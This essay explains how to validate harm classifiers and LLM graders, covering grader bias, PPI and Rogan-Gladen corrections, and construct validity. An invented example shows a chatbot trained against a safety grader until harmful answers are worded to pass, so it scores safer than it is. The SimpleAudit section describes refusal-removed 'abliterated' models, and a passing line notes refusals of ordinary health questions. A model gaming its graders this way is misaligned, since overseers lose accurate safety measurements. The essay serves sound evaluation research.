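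Experiments differ on whether student models that copy their teachers more closely usually perform better. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong correlation between fidelity and the benefit of distillation when teacher and student had the same design, although no student matched its teacher completely. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only weak and statistically insignificant correlations between agreement and performance in language models. A developer therefore cannot assume that rising agreement with the teacher means a student is becoming more accurate.

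The developer must also measure agreement on new messages of the kind the student will handle. Overall agreement, like plain accuracy, is too easy a test when harm is rare, so the developer should report the percentage of messages flagged by the teacher that the student also flags, and the percentage flagged by the student that the teacher also flags.

### When a written policy defines the harm

Some classifiers are meant to apply a rule whether or not the rule is wise. CoPE, for example, is a language model that reads a content policy and a message and decides whether the message breaks the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues, who trained it, argue that large platforms mostly forbid their frontline reviewers to use discretion, so policy teams try to write rules that give the same answer whoever applies them. They trained CoPE on contradictory policies, so the same message could break one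 policy and be acceptable under another, and a general sense of what is offensive would not have been enough to get the answers right.

OpenAI tests its own policy-reading classifiers similarly. In its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a model gets credit for a message only if it matches the "golden set" labels for every policy supplied. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on this test and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. These scores look low partly because a mistake on one policy makes the whole message count as wrong. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score 47% if its errors were independent.

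Fidelity is a reasonable goal here, but it has to be fidelity to whoever decides what the policy means. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept that a company's policy or a regulation can define the harm. They then treat an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the policy as the right answer, which an automated grader (a program that judges other models' outputs) only approximates. If a contract requires a platform to remove every comment that a named tool scores above 0.8, the tool's score is the deciding standard, so agreement with the tool is accuracy. Usually, though, a policy team makes the final decision, and the tool can apply the policy incorrectly.

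Most of CoPE's training labels came from such a tool, SafetyKit, a labelling program that runs on GPT-4. It labelled each text twice, once under the policy and once under a reworded version. The researchers read only the texts on which the two labels differed. This saved a great deal of work, but nobody reviewed texts that SafetyKit mislabelled the same way both times.

On the team's own hate-speech test set, CoPE reached an F1 of 91%, against 87% for GPT-4o. On Ethos, a hate-speech benchmark from other researchers, both scored 84%. CoPE may have learned some of SafetyKit's tendencies along with the policies, which would help it only on the team's own set. But Ethos also defines hate speech differently, so the two results don't establish whether it did.

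### Errors that fall on every system alike

A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better may not need an accurate tool. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) use reference answers from a language model, GPT-5 Mini, for 57,750 engineering questions. They argue that the benchmark measures relative performance, and that errors in the reference answers "affect all models equally" and so don't change the rankings.

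Their results give the argument some support. Three automated graders scored seven models on a five-point scale. The strictest grader averaged 0.41 points below the overall mean and the most lenient averaged 0.29 above it, but all three ranked the models in the same order.

Model rankings can stay the same even when the dataset changes greatly. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets.

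A formula in Chouldechova and colleagues shows when the argument holds. Let α be the share of a system's answers that are truly harmful, s the grader's sensitivity and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the grader flags a share of

sα + f(1 − α).

If s and f are the same for systems A and B, the difference between their expected scores is

(s − f)(α_A − α_B).

As long as the grader flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones, the more harmful system gets the worse score on average. If the grader flags 80% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, true rates of 30% and 20% become measured rates of 31% and 24%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the ranking stays the same.

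A grader that is equally accurate on two equally unsafe systems can still give them different scores. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each system's answers are harmful and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet it flags 46% of one system's answers as harmful and 60% of the other's. These figures imply that the grader catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Real graders can also make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two graders often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models.

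Tuning one system to the grader creates this unevenness. As an invented example, suppose chatbots A and B each give 200 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, and s and f are again 0.8 and 0.1. B's developer does general safety work without using the grader, which makes 50 of B's harmful answers harmless. A's developer trains A against the grader. Of the 160 harmful answers from A that the grader used to catch, 20 become harmless and 100 stay harmful but are now worded so that the grader passes them.

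| | Either chatbot before | B after general safety work | A after training against the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 200 | 150 | 180 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| True rate of harm | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Measured rate of harm | 24% | 20.5% | 12% |

The grader rates chatbot A as much safer than chatbot B, although A gives more harmful answers. It catches 80% of B's harmful answers but only 22% of A's.

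ERI is open to the same problem. Naser and colleagues publish 45,415 of its records for training, and a model trained on them would learn the mistakes of GPT-5 Mini, which wrote the reference answers, along with its knowledge. Even without such training, graders may favour related models, and OpenAI made GPT-5 Mini, the top-ranked model, GPT-5, and one of the three graders. Naser and colleagues say that the model that wrote the answers, the models under test and the graders share no training pipeline, but this is hard to accept for the three OpenAI models.

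Naser and colleagues also estimate that at most 1.7% of the reference answers are seriously wrong, because the strongest models scored poorly on only that share of questions. But if those models made the same mistake as the reference answer, they would have scored well, so the estimate leaves out shared errors. They themselves warn about "teaching to the test" and plan a subset of questions checked by human experts.

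Wrong labels can change which model ranks higher even when nobody has tuned a model to match a tool. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compares two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, as the share of mislabelled test items rises. ResNet-50 does better at the original share of 2.9%, but once the share passes 9%, ResNet-18 is more accurate on the corrected labels. A developer who trusted the original labels would then tend to pick the less accurate model.

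### Comparing models without any labels

Gautam and colleagues propose three tests for checking a grader's comparisons when nobody can supply correct answers. In their program, SimpleAudit, one language model (the auditor) holds a conversation with the model under test (the target), and another (the grader) rates how badly the target behaved. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

One test is whether the scores separate safe models from deliberately unsafe ones. The researchers compared ordinary models with "abliterated" copies, altered to remove the internal feature that makes a model refuse requests. With the largest local auditor and grader, the AUC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for target models of three sizes, with ten runs of each version. Across the four pairings of auditor and grader that the researchers considered reliable, the lowest AUC was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval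 from 0.71 to 1.00.

Another question is whether the scores depend more on the target than on the apparatus. The researchers measured this with partial η², the variance a factor explains divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the grader. These values need not add up to one. The target's lead was narrower among ordinary safe models alone, which are the ones a buyer would usually compare: 0.86, against 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the grader.

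The last test is stability. For safe models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and the score from nine runs was 0.9 points from it. The drop to 0.9 overstates the gain in precision, because the nine runs are among the ten. Leaving out one run moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.9. A fresh set of ten runs would typically land nearly 3 points from the long-run average. That is precise enough for the larger differences the researchers report between models, such as the 14 points between the 4-billion-parameter versions of Borealis and Gemma 3.

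The tests can identify a bad measure. Gautam and colleagues applied them to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that rates conversations on 38 scales. The "concerning" scale passed. Scores on the scale for unprompted bizarre behaviour depended mainly on the target model but failed to separate safe from unsafe models, with AUCs of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54.

However, passing these tests does not show that a score measures safety. A program that counted refusals would probably pass all three, since abliteration removes refusals, but it would also give a higher score to a model that refused ordinary health questions. The main tests used targets, auditors and graders from the Qwen3.5 family only, so they could not reveal whether a grader scores one company's models more leniently than another's. They also would not detect that a vendor had tuned its model to the grader. Gautam and colleagues claim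 only that the scores respond to the target's behaviour. They leave it to local experts to decide whether the scenarios capture safety in Norwegian public services, and they have not yet compared the scores with human judgements.

### Claims that agreement can support

Agreement with a reference tool on new messages, without any human labels, is enough to support these claims:

- The classifier can stand in for the tool on that kind of message, apart from a stated share of disagreements.
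- A retrained classifier still makes nearly the same decisions as the previous version. If agreement falls, the developer knows that something has changed but not whether it has improved.
- The classifier follows a rule, provided that the rule makes the tool's output final.
- Where the classifier and the tool give different yes-or-no answers, one of them is wrong. The disagreements give human reviewers a list of messages to read.

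To claim that a classifier detects harm because it agrees with an established tool, a developer must also know how often the tool is wrong on the kind of messages tested. Ranking two systems by the tool's scores requires evidence that its error rates are similar for both.

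## The case for an independent sample of human labels

Only people who read the messages can show how often a tool misjudges them, and a developer who has such readers can check the classifier directly against their labels. On the strict view of validation, a performance figure is evidence that a classifier detects harm only if it is measured against human labels that were not used in tuning, made by people who never saw any tool's output.

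### Why a held-out split is not enough

Developers often set aside a fifth of their data before tuning and report results on that fifth. This keeps a setting that did well on the tuning data by luck from inflating the reported results. But if the reference tool also labelled the held-out data, any mistake the classifier shares with the tool still counts as correct.

Two tests that miss the same patients can make each other look more accurate than they are, as a medical example from Kohn and colleagues shows. Researchers tested 212 people with violent coughing fits for whooping cough. A bacterial culture, the traditional standard, found 8 cases, and a genetic test found 10. Measured against the culture, the genetic test caught 5 of 8 cases, a sensitivity of 62.5%. When the researchers added blood tests, the number of genuine cases rose to 27, and the genetic test's sensitivity fell to 10 of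 27, or 37%. Testing more patients with the same two tests would not have revealed the overestimate.

Statistics computed without correct answers cannot replace human labels either. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against checklists of ten claims. Zhu had constructed the answers, so every correct verdict was known. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect grader would therefore have scored almost the same as the model, which accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from the answers.

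### How to run the test

1. Freeze every setting. The weights, prompt and threshold stay as they are until the result is in. A developer who looks at the new labels and then moves the threshold has turned them into tuning data. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, add that anyone who chooses between automated graders needs a separate set of labels for that choice.
2. Draw new messages from the population of use. For the forum team, this means recent comments from its own forum, picked at random or with known probabilities.
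3. Label them blind. The labellers see the message and the definition of harm, but no scores or flags, and no hint of why anyone picked the message. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a lapse here: the labelling form displayed a language model's verdict, which pulls labellers towards it.
4. Include messages that the classifier passed, and keep the difficult ones.
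5. Report intervals. If a classifier catches 16 of 20 harmful messages, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

Excluding difficult cases can greatly inflate a test's measured accuracy. Kohn and colleagues compare studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Two studies, with 146 patients between them, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, but they may have left out patients whose scans were ambiguous. Another study, which took 183 consecutive patients and required a yes or no for each, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. A team that throws out every message its labellers disagreed about risks overestimating its classifier's accuracy in the same way.

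### Harm in the messages that the classifier passed

Many platforms have staff review the messages a classifier flags, and learn about the harmful messages it missed only when users complain. The flagged messages can be used to estimate the classifier's precision but not its sensitivity, which also depends on how many harmful messages it missed. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias.

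Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a test for a broken elbow, in which the doctor asks the patient to straighten their arm. All 647 patients who could not do so had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, only 58 had one, and two of those 58 had a fracture. For the other 253 patients, the researchers waited to see who came back with problems, and three did. If the 58 were typical, about six more of the 253 had fractures that nobody found, and the test's reported sensitivity was too high. Without those 58 X-rays, the researchers could not have estimated how many fractures were missed.

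A small sample of passed messages is often not enough to estimate how many harmful messages a classifier misses. Suppose a platform handles a million messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its classifier flags 20,000 messages, including 8,000 of the harmful ones, so its sensitivity is 80%. The other 2,000 are among the 980,000 messages it passed. A reviewer who reads 300 of these 980,000 at random has a 54% chance of finding no harmful messages. Finding none in 300 is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 1% among passed messages, which would mean 9,800 missed harmful messages and a sensitivity of 45%.

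### How many labels it takes

To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

harmful messages. For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. If 1% of messages are harmful, labellers must read some 24,600 random messages to find that many.

The platform can cut this cost by sampling according to the classifier's score. It labels a larger share of the messages that are likely to be harmful, then weights each label by the number of messages it stands for. In the invented example below, 30,000 messages scored just under the threshold.

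| | Flagged | Just under the threshold | All other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 20,000 | 30,000 | 950,000 |
| Labelled at random | 800 | 2,000 | 6,500 |
| Harmful messages found | 320 | 100 | 3 |
| Messages each label stands for | 25 | 15 | 146 |
| Estimated harmful messages | 8,000 | 1,500 | 438 |

The estimated sensitivity is 8,000 / 9,938, or 80.5%. The margin of error is still about 5 points, but the labellers read 9,300 messages instead of 24,600. Unlike the biased selection described earlier, this method gives every message a known chance of selection, so the weights can correct the imbalance. The labellers should receive the three groups shuffled together, or they will soon guess which messages the classifier flagged.

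Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring messages. The labellers found three harmful messages in that group. If they had found none, the estimate would have been 84%, and if they had found seven, it would have been 76%. With counts this small, the usual formula for the margin of error is only rough. The low-scoring group is worth labelling, even though reading it is tedious and turns up almost nothing, because it contains the harmful messages that the classifier misses.

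*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, uses this kind of weighting. It estimates the classifier's sensitivity at 0.999 (95% interval 0.997 to 1.000) from only 174 reports that reviewers had checked. The researchers make clear that this estimate applies only to the group of reports they sampled from. Reports outside that group could contain other cases.

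### Correcting the tool's count

A regulator may only want to know what share of a platform's messages is harmful, or how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, without needing a verdict on each message. A small sample of human labels can then correct the reference tool's count instead of replacing the tool.

The oldest method comes from a 1978 article on medical screening by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. It works backwards through the formula given earlier for the share of answers that a grader flags. If *p* is the tool's flag rate, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity, the Rogan-Gladen estimator of the true share of harmful messages, θ, is

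θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the tool flagged 17%, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The corrected share is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%, which is the true figure. The correction does not identify which messages the tool got wrong.

The corrected estimate depends on which human labels are used. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, used a language model to sort posts by purpose and then applied the correction. The share of promotional posts fell from 23.9% to 15.0%. The share of educational posts fell from 23.3% to 19.5% with the agreed labels, but it would have been 12.7% with one annotator's labels and 24.0% with the other's.

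The formula's denominator is the Youden index. When it is small, the formula magnifies every error in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Even with a good tool, these estimates need enough positive and negative labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue of films was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

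The correction is also unreliable when harm is rare. If one message in a thousand is harmful and the tool's specificity is 99%, it wrongly flags about ten harmless messages for every harmful message sent. A small error in the estimated specificity can then change the corrected count by more than the number of harmful messages. *Counting the Uncounted* avoids this by applying the correction only within a group of reports where cases are far more common. A different problem arises when the tool flags nothing, because no formula can then recover a rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated grader that reported no defects in one set of conversations. The grader is so insensitive that this result is almost no evidence of how many defects it missed.

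Tuning creates a more serious problem, because it changes the error rates that the correction relies on. In the earlier invented example, the developer trained a chatbot against a grader until the grader flagged 12% of its answers, when 18% were harmful. Before the training, the grader's sensitivity was 80% and its specificity 90%. Correcting the 12% with those old figures gives 2.9%, which is much further from the true 18% than the raw score is. The labels for a correction must therefore be of answers from the tuned system.

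Error rates can differ between systems even without such training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with a known answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but raw grades from a third model, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The grader's Youden index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

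### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), skips sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the tool's average is from the human average on the labelled sample and subtracts that difference from the tool's average on everything else:

θ = (tool's flag rate on the large set) − (tool's flag rate on the sample − human rate on the sample).

Suppose the tool flags 17% of 100,000 messages. People label another 1,000 messages from the same source and find 9.5% of them harmful, while the tool flags 16%. The tool is 6.5 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 messages is 17 − 6.5 = 10.5% harmful. This is higher than the 9.5% people found because the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of messages that the tool flags.

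The adjustment can also add noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore starts from the human rate and applies only part of it:

θ = (human rate on the sample) + λ × (tool's flag rate on the large set − tool's flag rate on the sample).

The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the tool out of the estimate. For this tool the best value is about 0.44, which gives an estimate of 9.5 + 0.44 × 1 ≈ 9.9%.

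Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for these methods. With a true harm rate of 10%, 1,000 random human labels and 100,000 messages scored by a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the formulas give these margins:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.8 |
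| PPI | ±2.0 |
| PPI++ | ±1.5 |

With this tool, Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI both give worse estimates than the human labels alone. PPI++ does help, but only as much as about 450 more human labels would. With a better tool, one with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, PPI++ would make the 1,000 labels as informative as more than 6,000. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that no method can beat PPI++ when the labels are yes or no and the analyst knows nothing else about the messages.

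Since late 2025, several groups have applied these corrections to language models that grade other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The raw grades gave biased win rates for all six chatbots tested, and the correction brought the bias close to zero. But none of the seven graders tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

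Feng and colleagues study whether to certify that a system's failure rate is below a set limit, a decision that matters more directly for safety. They used a language model to grade small toxicity classifiers on two datasets of abusive comments and to grade an older chatbot on a set of safety questions. They estimated the grader's error rates from a small sample of human labels, and their test required stronger evidence when those estimates were uncertain. This kept the chance of approving an unsafe system near 5%. With an accurate grader, the test approved safe systems much more often than a test using human labels alone. PPI usually did even better.

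PPI++ also did best in Fiedler's biology comparison, where it used separate labels for each model. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points excluded the true value. No correction can be trusted fully when the grader is this poor. Corrections are also less reliable with very small samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that does not report corrected results from fewer than 15 human labels.

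### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Latent-class models are meant to measure a tool's accuracy without any correct answers to compare against. Hui and Walter introduced the approach for medical tests that have no gold standard. They treated the patient's true condition as a hidden variable and estimated each test's accuracy from how often the tests agreed.

With two tests and two populations, the model has six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the rate of disease in each population. Each population gives the shares of people who are positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. These four shares must add up to 1, so each population provides three independent figures, and two populations provide six, just enough to estimate the six unknowns. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*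 gives the general condition that R tests require at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations, so three tests need only one.

The model rests on assumptions that *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* spells out. The populations must have different rates of disease, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must make their errors independently among subjects with the same true condition. The last assumption lets the model multiply probabilities. If π is the rate of disease, the share of subjects positive on both tests is

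Se₁ × Se₂ × π + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − π).

Tuning one classifier to another breaks this assumption. In the 1,000-message example, setting B and the reference tool both have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and they share most of their mistakes. If the developer runs both on two forums with different rates of harm, and their error patterns don't change between forums, Hui and Walter's equations give an estimated sensitivity of 97.7% and specificity of 99.0% for both. The estimated rate of harm in the original 1,000 messages is then 16.5%, while the true rate is 10%.

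This happens because the model treats accuracy as the only source of agreement. When both programs flag the same harmless joke, the model counts the joke as probably harmful. The error doesn't show up as a poor fit, since six unknowns can fit six figures exactly. The same equations would return the correct values for setting A, whose errors are independent of the tool's.

Medical researchers know that diagnostic tests can err together. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that ignoring this dependence can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence, and recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which are likely to err together. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an intestinal infection in sheep and goats, used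 two antibody tests that measure the same biological process and two tests of other kinds. The researchers added terms that allow the antibody tests' errors to coincide. A developer with only a classifier and its reference tool would need two such terms, and would then have to estimate eight unknowns from six figures. That requires more information, and human labels are the obvious source.

### Where to spend the labels

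Using several automated graders gives some idea of how uncertain a safety score is before anyone pays for human labels. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this to AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether chatbots give unsafe answers in 12 hazard categories. Three language models graded 141 answers from four chatbots, using several wordings of the grading instructions. Messing then estimated how much each part of the process contributed to the variance of the average safety score.

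The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Disagreement between graders about particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected each grader added 12.4%. Together, these grader-related sources made up 73% of the variance. Differences between answers within the same hazard category contributed 20.8%. The grader-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one grader, so no single unusual model was responsible. The study is small, with only three graders, and the exact percentages would change with other graders.

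Scoring thousands more answers with one grader would therefore leave most of the uncertainty. Messing projects that using three graders and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. The largest design considered, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 5%.

Adding graders makes the average steadier, but it can't show which grader is right, and averaging keeps any mistake they all make. Messing says that finding the most accurate grader requires human labels or some other source of correct answers. A sensible budget would therefore fund a few different graders first, then human labels, then more machine-graded answers.

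If the aim is only to find out which of two programs is more accurate, human labels are most useful on the items where the two disagree. Setting A and the reference tool disagree on 159 of the 1,000 messages, so readers would need to label only those to compare the two.

The same shortcut would be misleading for setting B. It would correctly show that B is no better than the tool, but it would miss the 98 mistakes they share. A random sample of 100 messages on which B and the tool agree would turn up about ten of those mistakes. Any team that sends only disagreements to its labellers should also send a random sample of the agreements.

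### Cost and drift

Many teams cannot afford 9,300 labels, let alone 24,600, but they can accept a wider margin of error. If sensitivity is near 80%, estimating it to within 10 points takes about 62 harmful messages, which means labelling about 6,200 random messages at 1% prevalence. Teams can also report only the classifier's precision and state that its sensitivity is unknown. In the million-message example, labelling 400 flagged messages would be enough to estimate precision to within 5 points.

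Corrections save less labelling than their low label counts suggest. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels can bring the width of a corrected interval below 10 points, but in their example the corrected rate is zero, and the interval stops there because a rate cannot be negative. If the same grader had approved half of the answers instead of 30%, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide from 200 labels. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 labelled items for each of two systems gave an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for the difference between them, which is too wide to tell which system was better. The cost objection is therefore strongest for rare harms and close comparisons. But using a tool's labels does not solve the problem in those cases, because it replaces a wide interval with an error of unknown size.

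The other objection is that any human sample goes out of date. Users invent new slang, and companies replace their models. How much this matters depends on what has changed. Suppose the share of harmful messages rises from 10% to 20%, but the tool's sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 90%. The tool now flags 24% of messages. Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates gives the correct 20%, while PPI with the old sample subtracts the old 7-point difference between the flagged and harmful shares and gives 17%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, despite its larger variance.

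If new slang also cuts the tool's sensitivity to 60%, it flags only 20% of messages, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate is 14%. No calculation on the old labels can detect this. The remedy is to label a small random sample regularly, perhaps 400 messages a month. That would measure a harm rate of 10% to within about 3 points and require 4,800 labels a year. A reference tool doesn't avoid the problem, because it also goes out of date, and a classifier tuned to it may miss the same new slang.

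Regular labelling also gives the team new test samples. Once the developers have studied the classifier's mistakes on a sample and made changes, that sample is no longer a strictly independent test. They can then add its labelled messages to the training data and test the new version on messages that arrived later.

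## The case for testing what the classifier measures in several ways

Every method in the previous section treats human labels as correct. But people who have read the same definition of toxicity can still disagree about a sarcastic reply or an insult between friends, and no instrument can settle the disagreement. In the study of Arabic cryptocurrency posts, the corrected share of educational posts was almost twice as high with one annotator's labels as with the other's. Some researchers conclude that a contested construct has no gold standard, and that human labels are another imperfect measurement of it. In their view, a developer who claims that a classifier measures toxicity needs several kinds of evidence, each of which could have counted against the claim.

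### Validity without a gold standard

Personality testing had the same difficulty in the 1950s. Psychologists usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, but they had no criterion they fully trusted for traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a psychologist who thinks that patients who count the dots in a drawing test are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter, so the psychologist has no reason to assume that the psychiatrist's rating is correct and the test is wrong.

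A measure can even become more reliable than the criterion that first justified it. People trusted the first thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. They came to trust thermometers over touch because different observers got the same reading and because the readings made other regularities, such as constant melting points, clearer. A classifier could also become more reliable than its human labels, but a developer could not show this by measuring agreement with those labels.

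Cronbach and Meehl propose replacing a single criterion with a "nomological network", a set of stated links between the construct and things people can observe. Their example is a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it also correlates .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. For the forum's filter, the team might predict that high-scoring comments draw more angry replies, and that scores correlate with swearing, but only partly.

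If a prediction fails, the classifier may be poor, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. A developer who changes the classifier or the theory in response must collect new data.

Cronbach and Meehl doubt that one number can usually express the result of validating a test, though data can set rough limits. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with an arithmetic test. Then at least .40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates .60 with performance on a practical puzzle that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share of variance that does reflect creativity is about 36%. The true share therefore probably lies between 36% and 84%.

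Samuel Messick extended the argument to the uses of a test. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) explains that he held that validation must also consider what happens when people act on the scores, and whether anyone should use the test for that purpose at all. Because side effects are hard to foresee, Messick recommended comparing a test with the plausible alternatives. A forum team would compare its filter with user reports or more moderators, and look at which users lose their comments under each.

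Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They point out that many computer systems are meant to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. Developers must infer these from something observable, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms blamed on such systems come from a mismatch between the construct and the stand-in. They also describe fairness as essentially contested, meaning that people disagree about what it is as well as how to measure it, and the same is true of toxicity.

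### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two measures can agree because they measure the same construct or because they use the same method. In 1920, E. L. Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated .63. Intelligence has little to do with voice quality, so the raters were probably basing both ratings on a general impression of each teacher.

To separate the two explanations, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, measure at least two constructs by at least two methods and correlate everything with everything else. They look for four things:

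1. Different methods of measuring one construct give correlated results.
2. That correlation is higher than the correlation between different constructs measured by different methods.
3. It is also higher than the correlation between different constructs measured by the same method.
4. The constructs relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

Suppose the forum team retrains its filter on the vendor's toxicity scores. The vendor also sells a profanity score. One group of readers rates 1,000 comments for toxicity, and a different group rates the same comments for profanity, so that no reader's general impression of a comment can affect both ratings. The matrix below uses invented figures. Those in brackets are reliabilities, which are correlations between two measurements of the same thing by the same method.

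| | Filter: toxicity | Vendor: profanity | Readers: toxicity | Readers: profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter: toxicity | (.98) | | | |
| Vendor: profanity | .80 | (.98) | | |
| Readers: toxicity | .55 | .35 | (.80) | |
| Readers: profanity | .66 | .80 | .40 | (.90) |

The retrained filter's toxicity score correlates .55 with the readers' ratings of toxicity, but .66 with their ratings of profanity and .80 with the vendor's profanity score. The filter therefore detects swearing better than toxicity. The readers were less consistent about toxicity, which lowers that correlation but does not explain the result. Dividing each correlation with the readers' ratings by the square root of their reliability still gives .70 for profanity and .61 for toxicity.

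Before the retraining, the filter's score correlated .65 with the readers' toxicity ratings, .50 with the vendor's profanity score and .40 with the readers' profanity ratings, which is the right order. The retraining raised its correlation with the vendor's toxicity score from .70 to .95, and a team that measured only that correlation would have reported a large improvement.

The comparison with the earlier filter matters because measures often fail these tests even without any tuning. Campbell and Fiske found few published matrices that met all their conditions. In one of the better ones, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves, and their teammates and the assessment staff also rated them. Trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated .48 with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were. That is slightly higher than the correlations between the two sources'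 ratings of assertiveness (.46) and of talkativeness (.43).

Staff and teammates agreed much better, with correlations of .71 for assertiveness and .82 for talkativeness. Campbell and Fiske mention several reasons for this, including that the staff had access to the teammates' ratings when they made their own, and that both groups saw the trainees from outside. Such a matrix works best when the methods it compares are as different as possible.

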